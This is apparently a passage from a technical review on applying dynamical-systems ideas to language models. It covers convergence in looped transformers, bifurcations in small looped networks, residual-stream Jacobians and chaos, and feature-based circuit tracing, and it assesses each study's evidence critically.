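In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 mathematical word problems. After every layer, they measured how far the state was from its value after the same layer in the last loop. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence for convergence is how early it becomes small.

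| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Result over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B parameters | 4 | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1B | 6 | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Parcae, 770M | 6 | 8 | Settles quickly |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 24 | 4 | Keeps drifting |

In the three models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point. If the whole block maps a state X to itself, then one full round starting from the second layer maps B₁(X), the state after the first layer, to itself, and the same holds for every later layer. The state therefore changes from layer to layer but follows the same closed path in every loop. The attention patterns also settle, so each layer ends up performing the same computation in every loop.

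The three models that settle all feed the original text back into the loop at every pass, and Ouro does not. To separate this from the effects of training, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights. Most of the designs were stable with the repeated input, and none were stable without it. Ouro's way of rescaling its states prevented stability even with the repeated input. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so without the repeated input the linear part of the loop is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all one. In Retrofitted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of that part had a magnitude of 0.48.

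They also trained small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, sets these eigenvalues. With ρ at 0.25, the model's predictions stayed about as good when it ran for far more than the 16 loops used in training. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing and the predictions became worse. This is better evidence than the comparison of the four models, because those models also differ in many other ways.

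Researchers can also test for fixed points without measuring distances. If the states have settled, later tokens should need only the final version of what earlier tokens stored. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, report that discarding the versions from earlier loops barely affects Huginn's accuracy on mathematical problems but makes Ouro's collapse. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model that they trained with a fixed number of loops, the same change cut accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. Training with varying numbers of loops largely prevented this loss.

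A phase portrait shows where a network's state would go after many repetitions, so it explains little about some looped models, which work best with only a few loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares coding models trained with one to four loops. On a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 43.0% with one loop to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three.

### Orbits, and different portraits with the same accuracy

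Huginn's developers noticed that the state for some tokens orbits or drifts steadily in one direction instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues counted these tokens across a set of test problems and found that they made up about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens when the problem came without further instructions, and 0.14% when it followed a long description of the character the model should adopt. With that description, 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye. The tokens may still matter despite being rare, because earlier reports linked the unusual motion to tokens that need extended computation.

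A bifurcation analysis of much smaller looped transformers found oscillation far more often. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with a 16-dimensional state to report whether a number was positive or negative, even if the number disappeared partway through. All 15 networks in the main experiment reached perfect accuracy. Kim then applied constant inputs that increasingly favoured one answer and followed the fixed point that represented the other.

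In some networks this fixed point merged with a saddle and disappeared in a fold. In others it lost stability in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation and the state began to circle, and in a third group it survived over the whole range. Of ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, five had folds, one had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one kept the fixed point, and three had a single stable state. One therefore could not infer the mechanism from accuracy, either here or in the two-neuron networks that solved one task in different ways.

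The mechanism determines how many loops a decision takes. Just past a fold, the state moves slowly through a bottleneck, as in the bistable neuron, and the number of loops is proportional to one over the square root of the distance to the fold. A problem a hundred times closer to the fold therefore takes ten times as many loops. Kim calculated the constant of proportionality from derivatives of the network at the fold, and the measured times in seven networks agreed to within a few percent. In the Neimark–Sacker network, the state circled about once every 42 loops and did not escape until the input was 29% above the bifurcation value.

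These networks also show that checking the eigenvalues of only the linear part of the loop cannot guarantee that a looped model will settle. Kim fixed that part's largest eigenvalue at 0.90, yet the largest eigenvalue of the full Jacobian still reached or crossed one as the input rose.

### Does the motion do any computing?

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested whether oscillation contributes to the answer in two small models, with 7 and 27 million parameters, that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Close to a solution, the slowest part of the smaller model's motion flips from side to side at almost every step. In the larger model, it spirals by about 4° per step.

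Near the solution, this motion only causes delay. When Park and Rusch removed it once and let the network continue, the rest of the state settled earlier and the answer stayed the same. The Jacobian at the fixed point predicted the time saved.

Halving the flipping motion in the smaller model before its answer had stabilised lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, while halving it afterwards had no effect. Removing the same amount of motion in a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. This suggests that the flipping helps the model reach its answer, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the 5.9-point loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps with the interval for the 1.1-point loss, which runs from 0 to 2.8. The test also needs repeating on the orbits in Huginn before it can support any conclusion about language models.

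The fixed point alone does not show how the network reached it, even without oscillation. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The model receives the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and must report the node a given number of steps from a starting node. A four-layer block, looped eight times, learned the task from all five random initializations.

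Sesodia and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read each intermediate node from the state after every layer. For a walk of four steps, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer appeared by the end of the fourth loop. Partway through the computation, the team replaced the state with one from a walk that started at a different node on the same ring. This affected the final answer, which showed that the model used these intermediate results. An ordinary 32-layer network, once it had learned the task at a lower learning rate, made none of the intermediate nodes readable until its last seven layers.

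The important events here all happen before the model reaches its final state, so a list of attractors would miss them. The method requires knowing what the intermediate steps should be, which is rarely possible for ordinary text. Sesodia and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to read such a chain of steps from Huginn found little evidence of one.

### When a settled answer is a correct one

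In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) asked whether a looped network that has settled has also found the right answer. In networks that solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, they measured the residual, which is how much one more update would change the state. A small residual shows that the state has nearly stopped changing, but a network can settle at a spurious attractor, the paper's term for a stable fixed point that represents a wrong answer.

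The phase portrait determines whether more updates or new starting states can help. If no attractor represents the right answer, neither can. If right and wrong attractors coexist, a new starting state may land in the right basin, while further updates only bring the state closer to the attractor it is already approaching. If the right attractor's basin covers nearly the whole state space, further updates are enough.

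The researchers tried to produce this last kind of portrait by starting each training run from a random state and adding a little noise to every update. On Sudoku, the network solved 86.4% of puzzles with 16 rounds of updates and 93.0% with 64. Running it from 128 starting states and combining the results raised the share solved to 99.8%.

They then compared choosing the most common answer across different starts with choosing the answer from the run with the smallest residual. Choosing by residual could be the worse method in the network without the special training, because some runs settled firmly on wrong answers, but it was the better method after the training. The paper therefore treats convergence as a learned proxy for correctness, whose reliability depends on the network's attractors.

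Park and Rusch's results support this. The smaller of their two existing models stopped as soon as its state settled, and 8.9% of its Sudoku answers were wrong. They also built a network whose state can keep rotating in certain directions without affecting the answer, and let it stop when everything else had settled. It stopped on 98% of puzzles and was wrong on 0.1% of those. Researchers can measure how well settling predicts correctness on Sudoku because each puzzle has one solution that anybody can check, but they have no such check for most questions people ask a language model.

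### A new portrait for every prompt

Retrofitted Llama has 2,048 numbers for each token, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives the loop a state of 204,800 dimensions. The fixed point it reaches is still easy to find by running the model. Checking that point's stability is also easier than it would be for an arbitrary matrix of this size. In these models, each token's state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its 100 diagonal blocks, one per token. At the earlier rate of a second for 1,000 dimensions, computing the eigenvalues takes about 14 minutes block by block and about 99 days for the full matrix.

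Finding every fixed point for a prompt is still infeasible, but running the model from several random initial states can test whether there is more than one. Huginn already starts each run from a random state.

The input to a looped language model changes much less than the input to a robot. The text stays the same during looping, so a portrait drawn with constant input is exact for the text as a whole. For a single token, the states of earlier tokens act as a changing input until they settle. Tokens do not settle in the order they appear. Huang, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between a token's position in the text and the number of loops it needed in Huginn. If the updates bring states closer together and the earlier tokens do settle, the token still reaches the fixed point that the settled text determines.

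Bifurcations are harder to define because words do not vary continuously. Kim could draw a bifurcation diagram because the input was a single number. One could gradually blend the numerical representations of two prompts of equal length, as Driscoll and colleagues blended the inputs for two tasks, but most of the intermediate points would not correspond to any text.

The main difficulty is that each prompt has its own fixed points, and no collection of portraits could cover every prompt. An explanation therefore has to rest on something the portraits share, and the steady cycle is one candidate. Blayney and colleagues found it in tests of everyday reasoning as well as in mathematics. In most of their models, the layers in the loop divided the computation much as the layers of a comparable ordinary transformer do. This description covers many prompts, but it leaves out what the model computes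 for any particular one.

### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Researchers have also used evolution to train networks at this scale. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of one set of weights, scores them, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Those models had already gained most of their abilities through gradient descent, so evolution only adjusted them. In the same year, Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a nonlinear recurrent language model from scratch, which makes it more similar to the evolved controllers.

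No published study appears to have mapped the fixed points or bifurcations of either kind of model. The recurrent model would be more informative to study because its nonlinear update allows several attractors under the same input. But it computes only with integers, so its state changes in jumps and a Jacobian could describe only a smooth approximation of it. Averaging over many altered copies also makes an evolution strategy behave much like gradient descent, so the networks it trains need not be as irregular as those produced by selecting individual mutants. Training the same recurrent network by both methods and comparing the fixed points would show whether the difference matters.

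## Transformers

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once to predict a token, rather than repeating one fixed rule as a looped transformer does, so drawing its phase portrait requires first deciding what counts as time. The state can move from layer to layer while the model processes a token, or from token to token while it writes. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls these the vertical and the horizontal trajectory. Fixed points and bifurcations have different meanings in each.

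### Depth as time

For each token, a transformer carries a vector from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Layer ℓ adds its output to this vector:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

This looks like one step of a simulated differential equation, except that every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step. If layer 10 leaves a state unchanged, layer 11 will usually change it. The number of steps is also small. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, whereas an attractor describes where states end up after unlimited time. The pullback attractors and stable responses of driven networks do not help, because their definitions also require infinitely many steps.

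Bifurcations disappear for the same reason. A finite chain of smooth layers computes a smooth function, so a gradual change in the input can change the output steeply but never make it jump. In the bistable neuron from earlier sections, the boundary between low and high outcomes becomes perfectly sharp only after infinite time. Two copies that start at 2.99 and 3.01, on either side of the separatrix, are only 0.24 apart after five time constants, and starting states between them lead to states in between. After 20 time constants, one copy is low and the other high, and only a tiny range of starting states still leads to a state in between.

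Eigenvalues also become less informative, because they describe what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. For example, the matrix that turns (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so a fixed point with this Jacobian would be stable in a network that updates in discrete steps. Yet one application turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), a vector about ten times as long. After ten applications, the length has fallen to about 0.2. Such a matrix is non-normal, which means it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For a layer that acts once, the singular values matter more, since they measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks a vector in a single step.

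### Generation as time

When a transformer generates text, its state is the whole text so far. This text grows with every token, so no state can recur and there are no fixed points.

If the model reads only its most recent tokens, its state has a fixed size. A model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads the last 3,096 has 10¹⁵⁴⁸⁰ possible states. If it always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), the text must eventually repeat itself, because the number of states is finite. A fixed point is a window filled with one token that the model predicts again, and the other attractors are loops of text. Chaos in the strict sense is impossible because a chaotic trajectory never repeats, but the repetition might begin only after more tokens than anyone could generate.

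Transformers can undergo abrupt changes similar to bifurcations when they choose the next token. The model gives every possible token a score that varies smoothly with the weights and the numerical representation of the prompt, but the choice of the highest-scoring token can change abruptly. When a small change takes the top two tokens through a tie, the output switches from one to the other and the text continues differently, much as a piecewise-linear network changes its behaviour at a border collision. A tie between two tokens has codimension 1, and a tie among three has codimension 2. Comparing the highest scores can show that a tie is near, but not how the rest of the text will change.

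Chatbots usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes, so the same text can have many continuations. An analysis then has to describe a distribution of texts rather than a single trajectory.

Ordinary attractors reappear when the whole model runs repeatedly on its own finished output. Jaca and colleagues mention that when Wang and colleagues did this with paraphrasing in 2025, the texts settled into repeating cycles.

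### Treating one layer as if it ran forever

Between May and November 2026, researchers published at least five dynamical studies of transformers. Four used trained models and one used an idealised system.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, in effect drew frozen-layer portraits, the counterpart of frozen-input portraits. They kept only the direction u of the residual stream, because a transformer rescales this vector before each computation. With one layer's weights held fixed, the direction follows

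du/dt = P_u(Vu + Φ(u))

The matrix V represents the information that attention brings in from other tokens, assuming that all tokens point in nearly the same direction. Φ is the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. P_u removes the component along u, since that component changes only the vector's length.

Mudarisov and colleagues searched for directions that barely move under this rule in two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small, older language models. Of 111 candidates, 91 looked like saddles, 11 like repellers and 9 like attractors. Another count in the paper, for the same models and tolerance, has 116 saddles among 140 candidates, so at least one search was probably incomplete. The candidates are only approximate fixed points, and Mudarisov and colleagues warn that the labels do not establish stability.

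A majority of saddles is also to be expected. In the smallest GPT-2, the direction has 767 degrees of freedom, and a candidate is a saddle if even one eigenvalue has a real part that differs in sign from the rest. If the signs were random, a search would almost never find anything but saddles. The 20 candidates that are not saddles are therefore more surprising than the 91 that are. The explanation may be that the equation's Jacobian subtracts the strength of the layer's outward push along u from every eigenvalue, so a strong enough push makes all their real parts negative.

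The interventions in the same study are better evidence about the real models. When Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the part of the feed-forward output that changes the direction of the residual stream vector, the loss rose by between 0.07 and 1.72, depending on the model. When they kept only the part that changes the vector's length, the loss rose by between 7.19 and 12.96, almost as much as when they removed the feed-forward output entirely. The models evidently rely on the feed-forward layers to change the direction of the residual stream, a conclusion that does not depend on any fixed point.

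### Following a small change through the layers

Jacobians remain useful without fixed points because they describe how a small change in a layer's input affects its output. Jaca and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. Small changes to a token's vector grew in the first layers, kept roughly the same size through the middle and shrank towards the end. A change's size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, as a linear description predicts.

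Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, and they conclude from this that trained transformers pass information through rotations. But a matrix of independent random numbers of the same size has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% are complex too. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show an effect of training.

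Their comparison with an untrained copy of OLMo does. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together, which shows how a small change at the first layer affects the last. They summarised the product by its effective rank:

r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ²/Σⱼ sⱼ²

The sᵢ are the singular values of the product. If the layers pass on changes equally well in n directions and block all others, r equals n. In OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. In the trained Llama model it was only 6.7, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

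Fernando and Guitchounts then removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues, which raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Layers with identical eigenvalues can thus pass on small changes very differently, so an analysis based on eigenvalues, such as fixed-point analysis, would miss most of this effect.

A low effective rank doesn't mean that about seven variables can describe Llama. Effective rank doesn't limit how many independent features can travel through the model, although Fernando and Guitchounts call the bottleneck an upper bound on that number. If a network amplifies one direction a hundredfold and passes 99 others on unchanged, all 100 reach the output, yet the effective rank is 1.1. Like principal component analysis, effective rank gives more weight to large effects, even though small ones may decide the outcome.

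The calculation also leaves out the context. Fernando and Guitchounts took each token's vector from real text but passed it through the layer without the surrounding tokens. Attention weights sum to 1 across the available tokens, so a single token always receives a weight of 1. These Jacobians therefore cannot show how changing a token's vector alters which tokens the model attends to.

### One linear map for all the layers

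If every layer did roughly the same thing, one rule would describe how the state changes from each layer to the next. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested a version of this idea in seven trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Koopman theory represents nonlinear dynamics by a linear operator that acts on functions of the state. For each of 57 exam subjects, Kayal and Dashti used 100 prompts to fit one matrix to predict the state after every layer from the state before it.

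In Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix's average relative error on five subjects was 0.190, only about 22% lower than the 0.245 error from predicting no change between layers. The matrix fit best in the middle layers, where it explained about 99% of the variance, compared with 73% at the last step and none at the first. Kayal and Dashti measured variance from zero, which also gives a high score to predicting no change, so even the 99% is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems.

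The result doesn't make fixed-point analysis possible again. Every prediction started from the model's true state, so errors could not build up over 36 layers as they would in a simulation. Like any linear map, the matrix would also miss a choice between two attractors. Kayal and Dashti tried a nonlinear alternative and concluded that it did not help. But the alternative's best error was 0.64, much worse than predicting no change, so the comparison is better evidence about that particular fit than about whether the layers are linear.

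The matrices differ by subject. Kayal and Dashti compared the matrices' main directions and found that a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. They did not alter those directions in the model, so it is uncertain whether the model's answers depend on them.

### Is there chaos?

*From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) describes an idealised system without feed-forward layers. Tokens are particles on an ellipse, and they move one another through attention. The weights stay constant over time, which makes the system more like a looped transformer than an ordinary one, so fixed points and bifurcations have their usual meaning.

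If the weights satisfy a certain symmetry, every trajectory converges to a fixed point, but training does not enforce this symmetry. Mireles James proved that without it, even three particles can circle forever, and also computed a bifurcation diagram for β, which sets how strongly attention concentrates on the best match. A pair of periodic orbits appears near β = 0.409, apparently in a fold, and one of them seems to lose stability in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation near 0.586. At β = 1.25, the largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.11, so small differences double roughly every six units of time.

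Mireles James also linked 20 such groups into a system of 60 particles. Of the 40 largest Lyapunov exponents, 26 were above 0.01, compared with 20 when the groups were not linked. But coupling can also remove chaos. With two groups, one way of combining the attention within and between groups preserved the chaos, while another ended it. When the coupling was a hundred times weaker, the first method ended the chaos and the second preserved it.

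Trained transformers may never run long enough for chaotic dynamics to matter. In the 60-particle runs, Mireles James discarded the first 2,000 units of time and averaged over the next 16,000. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and the time each layer represents depends on the size of its update. Mireles James also leaves open whether trained models use chaotic dynamics at all.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in text that the trained DeepSeek model generated. They added a tiny perturbation to the numerical representation of a prompt and used greedy decoding to continue both versions. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly diverged.

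Jaca and colleagues interpret the separation of the two runs as a sign of chaos, but near ties between tokens could explain it equally well. The exponential growth expected in a chaotic system fitted the distances poorly, and they could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. Once a token differs, the model is continuing two different texts. Replacing the first differing token with the original one would help to distinguish the explanations. If the two runs then agreed for another long stretch, the separation would have come mainly from that token rather than from a growing hidden difference.

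Another of their experiments tested how the perturbation spreads by varying how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short attention windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed identical because the perturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. The next token therefore depends on a stretch of past states, so a plot of the current state alone is a projection that omits most of the system.

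Plotting a transformer's hidden states as a trajectory can suggest dynamics that are not there. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) tracked the final-layer state from token to token in more than 25,000 reasoning texts from Llama models. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4, which Anderson takes as evidence that transformer reasoning is inherently oscillatory. But unrelated random points would give about −0.5, because successive steps share a point that enters the two differences with opposite signs, so a negative average can arise without oscillation.

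### Splitting the state into features

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, handles high dimensionality differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. A program's memory can have more possible states than anyone could examine, yet programmers can understand it because it consists of variables with separate meanings. Olah argues that the same approach can avoid the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of a space's volume with its number of dimensions, if researchers can split a network's activity into features that they can understand one at a time.

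The ten unconnected switches from earlier are easy to analyze because understanding one explains them all. Similarly, 1,000 features with ten possible levels each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but if each feature acts independently, researchers only need to study 10,000 cases. If every pair of features can interact, the number rises to about 50 million. If the effect of each feature depends on all the others, researchers have to study every combination. Breaking a network into features therefore helps only if the features interact sparsely, which researchers have to establish for each network.

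Individual neurons are usually poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributes this to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which they can do if few features are active at once. In two dimensions, for example, three directions 120° apart can represent three features. The direction identifies the feature when only one is active, but when all three are equally active, they cancel out and the information is lost.

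Researchers try to recover such features with a sparse dictionary, which approximates each activity vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction of a feature and fᵢ is its strength. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the number or total strength of active features. The dictionary usually has more features than x has dimensions, so unlike a low-rank description, it increases the number of variables. It simplifies the explanation only because most features are inactive on any given text.

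The critique *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether such features can account for everything a network represents. Finding many meaningful directions with a dictionary does not settle this, because the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct may also affect the output.

### A graph for one prompt

Features alone do not explain a computation, so researchers also trace how features affect one another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted sparse modules into GPT-2 Small that made the paths through its feed-forward layers and between tokens strictly linear. It then applied the method to a few simple behaviours, such as tracking brackets.

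Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, builds an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that approximates the output of the feed-forward layers.
2. Run the prompt, and record the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. Hold both constant.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the scores of possible next tokens. With the attention and rescaling fixed, these contributions are linear and add up.
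4. Add error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

Researchers can then change a feature in the original model and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

The graphs are incomplete. According to Knowledge Atlas, the model with the largest transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers chose the same top token as the original model on only half of the prompts. Error nodes correct for this in a graph, but they do not explain the missing computation. The original graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why it attended to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns by interactions between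 features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features automatically, but it presents evidence only from short factual prompts in the small model Gemma-2-2B and does not claim that its results would carry over to long chains of reasoning.

An attribution graph resembles linearisation at one state, since both replace a nonlinear network with a linear description for one prompt. They answer different questions, however. A Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, while a graph divides up the activity that actually occurred. The difference is easiest to see in attention, which multiplies a weight a by a value v. A small change has two effects:

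δ(av) = a δv + v δa

Suppose an attention weight is 0.5 and the value it multiplies is 4, so together they contribute 2 to the output. If a change raises the value by 0.1, the output rises by 0.05. If the same change also raises the weight by 0.1, the output rises by about another 0.4. A full Jacobian includes both effects, but a graph with fixed attention includes only the first. Jaca and colleagues traced all the state-dependent amplification in attention to the term that such a graph omits. The Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts omit it too, because a lone token's attention weight cannot change.

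A graph also leaves out features that were inactive on the prompt, even if a slightly different prompt would have activated them. Neither description necessarily applies to another prompt. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, one Jacobian could describe every trajectory that passed near the same fixed point, so 26 points were enough to explain how the network performed the task. Prompts in a transformer share no such points, but they can share features, and a connection that reappears in many graphs explains more than one prompt.

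### The four obstacles compared

The table shows how the obstacles found in evolved CTRNNs apply to language models. Several obstacles must be judged separately for recurrent and looped models, and for depth and generation in transformers.

| Obstacle | Evolved CTRNNs | Recurrent or looped language models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of state dimensions | Present: the number of fixed points can grow exponentially with the number of neurons | Recurrent layers: absent for a given text if every gate stays below a value less than one, because there is only one stable response. Looped: carried over, because finding every fixed point for a prompt is infeasible | Changed in form: depth has no fixed points to list, but there are many features and each prompt needs its own graph |
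| High-codimension bifurcations | Present in a map of all networks of one size, but a single robot with few sensors rarely meets them | Recurrent layers: absent at constant input, because a linear update cannot create a second isolated fixed point. Looped: unknown, because the known bifurcations come from much smaller networks | Depth: absent, because a finite chain of smooth layers has no bifurcations. Generation: changed in form, because ties among several tokens take their place |
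| Changing inputs | Present: sensor readings change before the network settles | Recurrent layers: carried over, because every token changes the update. Looped: absent for the text as a whole, which stays fixed during the loops | Changed in form: each layer has different weights, and during generation each output becomes part of the next input |
| Lack of structure that can be drawn | Present: a drawing of a few variables can hide the one that decides the outcome | Carried over: the states are much larger, and a projection can mislead in the same way | Changed in form: researchers can draw a graph of features for one prompt, but it contains unexplained errors and may not apply to other prompts |
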